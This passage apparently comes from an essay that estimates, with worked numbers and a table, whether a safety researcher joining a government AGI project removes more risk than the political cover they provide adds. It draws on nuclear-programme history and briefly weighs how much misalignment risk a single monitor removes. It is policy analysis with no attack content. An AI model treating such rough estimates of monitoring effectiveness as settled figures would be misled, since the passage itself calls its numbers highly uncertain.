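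Some effects are missing from this estimate. A researcher might find evidence that leads to a pause. A 2 per cent chance of this would add 0.3 percentage points to the benefit, if the pause avoided the same 15 points of risk. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a researcher who helps one project speed up may add to the danger from another. The researcher also gives up whatever good they could have done outside.

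### Who would take the job instead

The estimate assumes the job would otherwise stay unfilled, but a project will usually hire someone else if one candidate declines. The researcher is responsible only for the difference between what they do and what that other person would have done.

Suppose a substitute would provide 40 per cent of the benefit and 90 per cent of the cover, as might happen if the specialist being replaced is skilled but unknown to legislators. By joining, the specialist adds 60 per cent of the benefit, or 0.006, but only 10 per cent of the harm, or 0.00075. The chance of tipping the leaders would have to exceed 40 per cent for joining to do more harm than good.

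Many less famous people might be able to do 90 per cent of a famous researcher's work but provide only 40 per cent of the cover. In that case, the famous researcher adds 0.001 of benefit and 0.0045 of harm. Joining would do net harm unless the chance of tipping the leaders were below about 1.1 per cent. A famous person with unusual skills could still do some good.

| Researcher | Risk removed, in percentage points | Risk added | Net reduction |
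|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else would take the job | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Skilled specialist with an unknown name | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.525 |
| Famous researcher whose work is easy to replace | 0.1 | 0.45 | −0.35 |
| Famous researcher whose work is hard to replace | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The unknown specialist does better than someone whom nobody could replace, because the project would have nearly all of the cover anyway.

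An obvious weakness of the replacement argument is that anyone can use it to excuse almost any job. It is also less reliable for a group. Each of ten well-known researchers might be right that the other nine would provide enough cover without them. But if all ten refused, the project would have to rely on whoever was left and might lose 70 per cent of its cover, though each refusal alone would have removed almost none. Candidates who know one another should therefore discuss the choice before deciding.

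If the project would otherwise hire a good researcher away from a university, a specialist who takes the job also leaves that researcher free to stay there and do useful work. And a project with slow vetting might otherwise leave the post empty for a year, which would make the specialist harder to replace than the 40 per cent figure implies.

### Which numbers history can narrow

Nobody can measure the baseline risk of a system that does not exist. The added risk of proceeding is no easier to estimate, because it depends on what people would have learned during a pause. The chance that safety staff tip the leaders toward proceeding is the hardest to observe, because even the leaders may not know what they would have done without them.

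Reasonable guesses therefore give very different answers. If the chance of tipping the leaders is between 1 and 20 per cent, joining adds 0.15 to 3 percentage points of risk. If the chance of adoption is between 10 and 80 per cent and the share of risk removed is between 1 and 20 per cent, joining removes 0.02 to 3.2 points. On balance, joining could change the risk by about three points in either direction.

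The nuclear programme provides the most evidence on adoption. Its leaders responded quickly to two of the six warnings compared earlier, acted on the old warheads after more than 15 years, and rejected the advice in the other three cases. That gives a 50 per cent success rate, but an AGI project might be over long before 15 years had passed. If only the quick responses count, the rate is one in three and the benefit falls to 0.67 of a percentage point, which is less than the risk added by encouraging racing. Six well-known cases are not a fair sample, but they do show that the chance of adoption depends on the request. A researcher could reasonably assume a chance above 50 per cent when proposing an easy remedy for a hazard that threatens the leaders' own plans, but should assume a much lower one when asking for a long pause.

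Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats the usefulness lost to a safety measure as an important predictor of whether the measure is politically feasible, but possibly not the main one. At Oak Ridge, for example, it also mattered who would take the blame for an accident.

SUBSAFE's record suggests that strict rules can remove a large share of a danger that engineers understand. No comparable record exists for misalignment, so the estimate's 10 per cent could easily be ten times too high for a single monitor.

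The cases offer weaker evidence about whether safety researchers give leaders cover to go ahead, but they suggest that determined leaders often manage without it. Truman overruled his advisers on the hydrogen bomb, and Google signed with the Pentagon despite its employees' protests. OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their work in 2026 although both had safety staff, so safety staff do not always keep a project going. No leader in these cases is known to have gone ahead because safety researchers were present. That is only mildly reassuring, because a leader who did so would have little reason to admit it.

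The political cover a safety researcher gives a project probably matters most while Congress is still deciding whether to fund it. If a well-known researcher's early support raised the chance of tipping that decision from 5 to 10 per cent, the expected added risk would rise to 1.5 percentage points. The same person could join a year after the vote and do much less harm.
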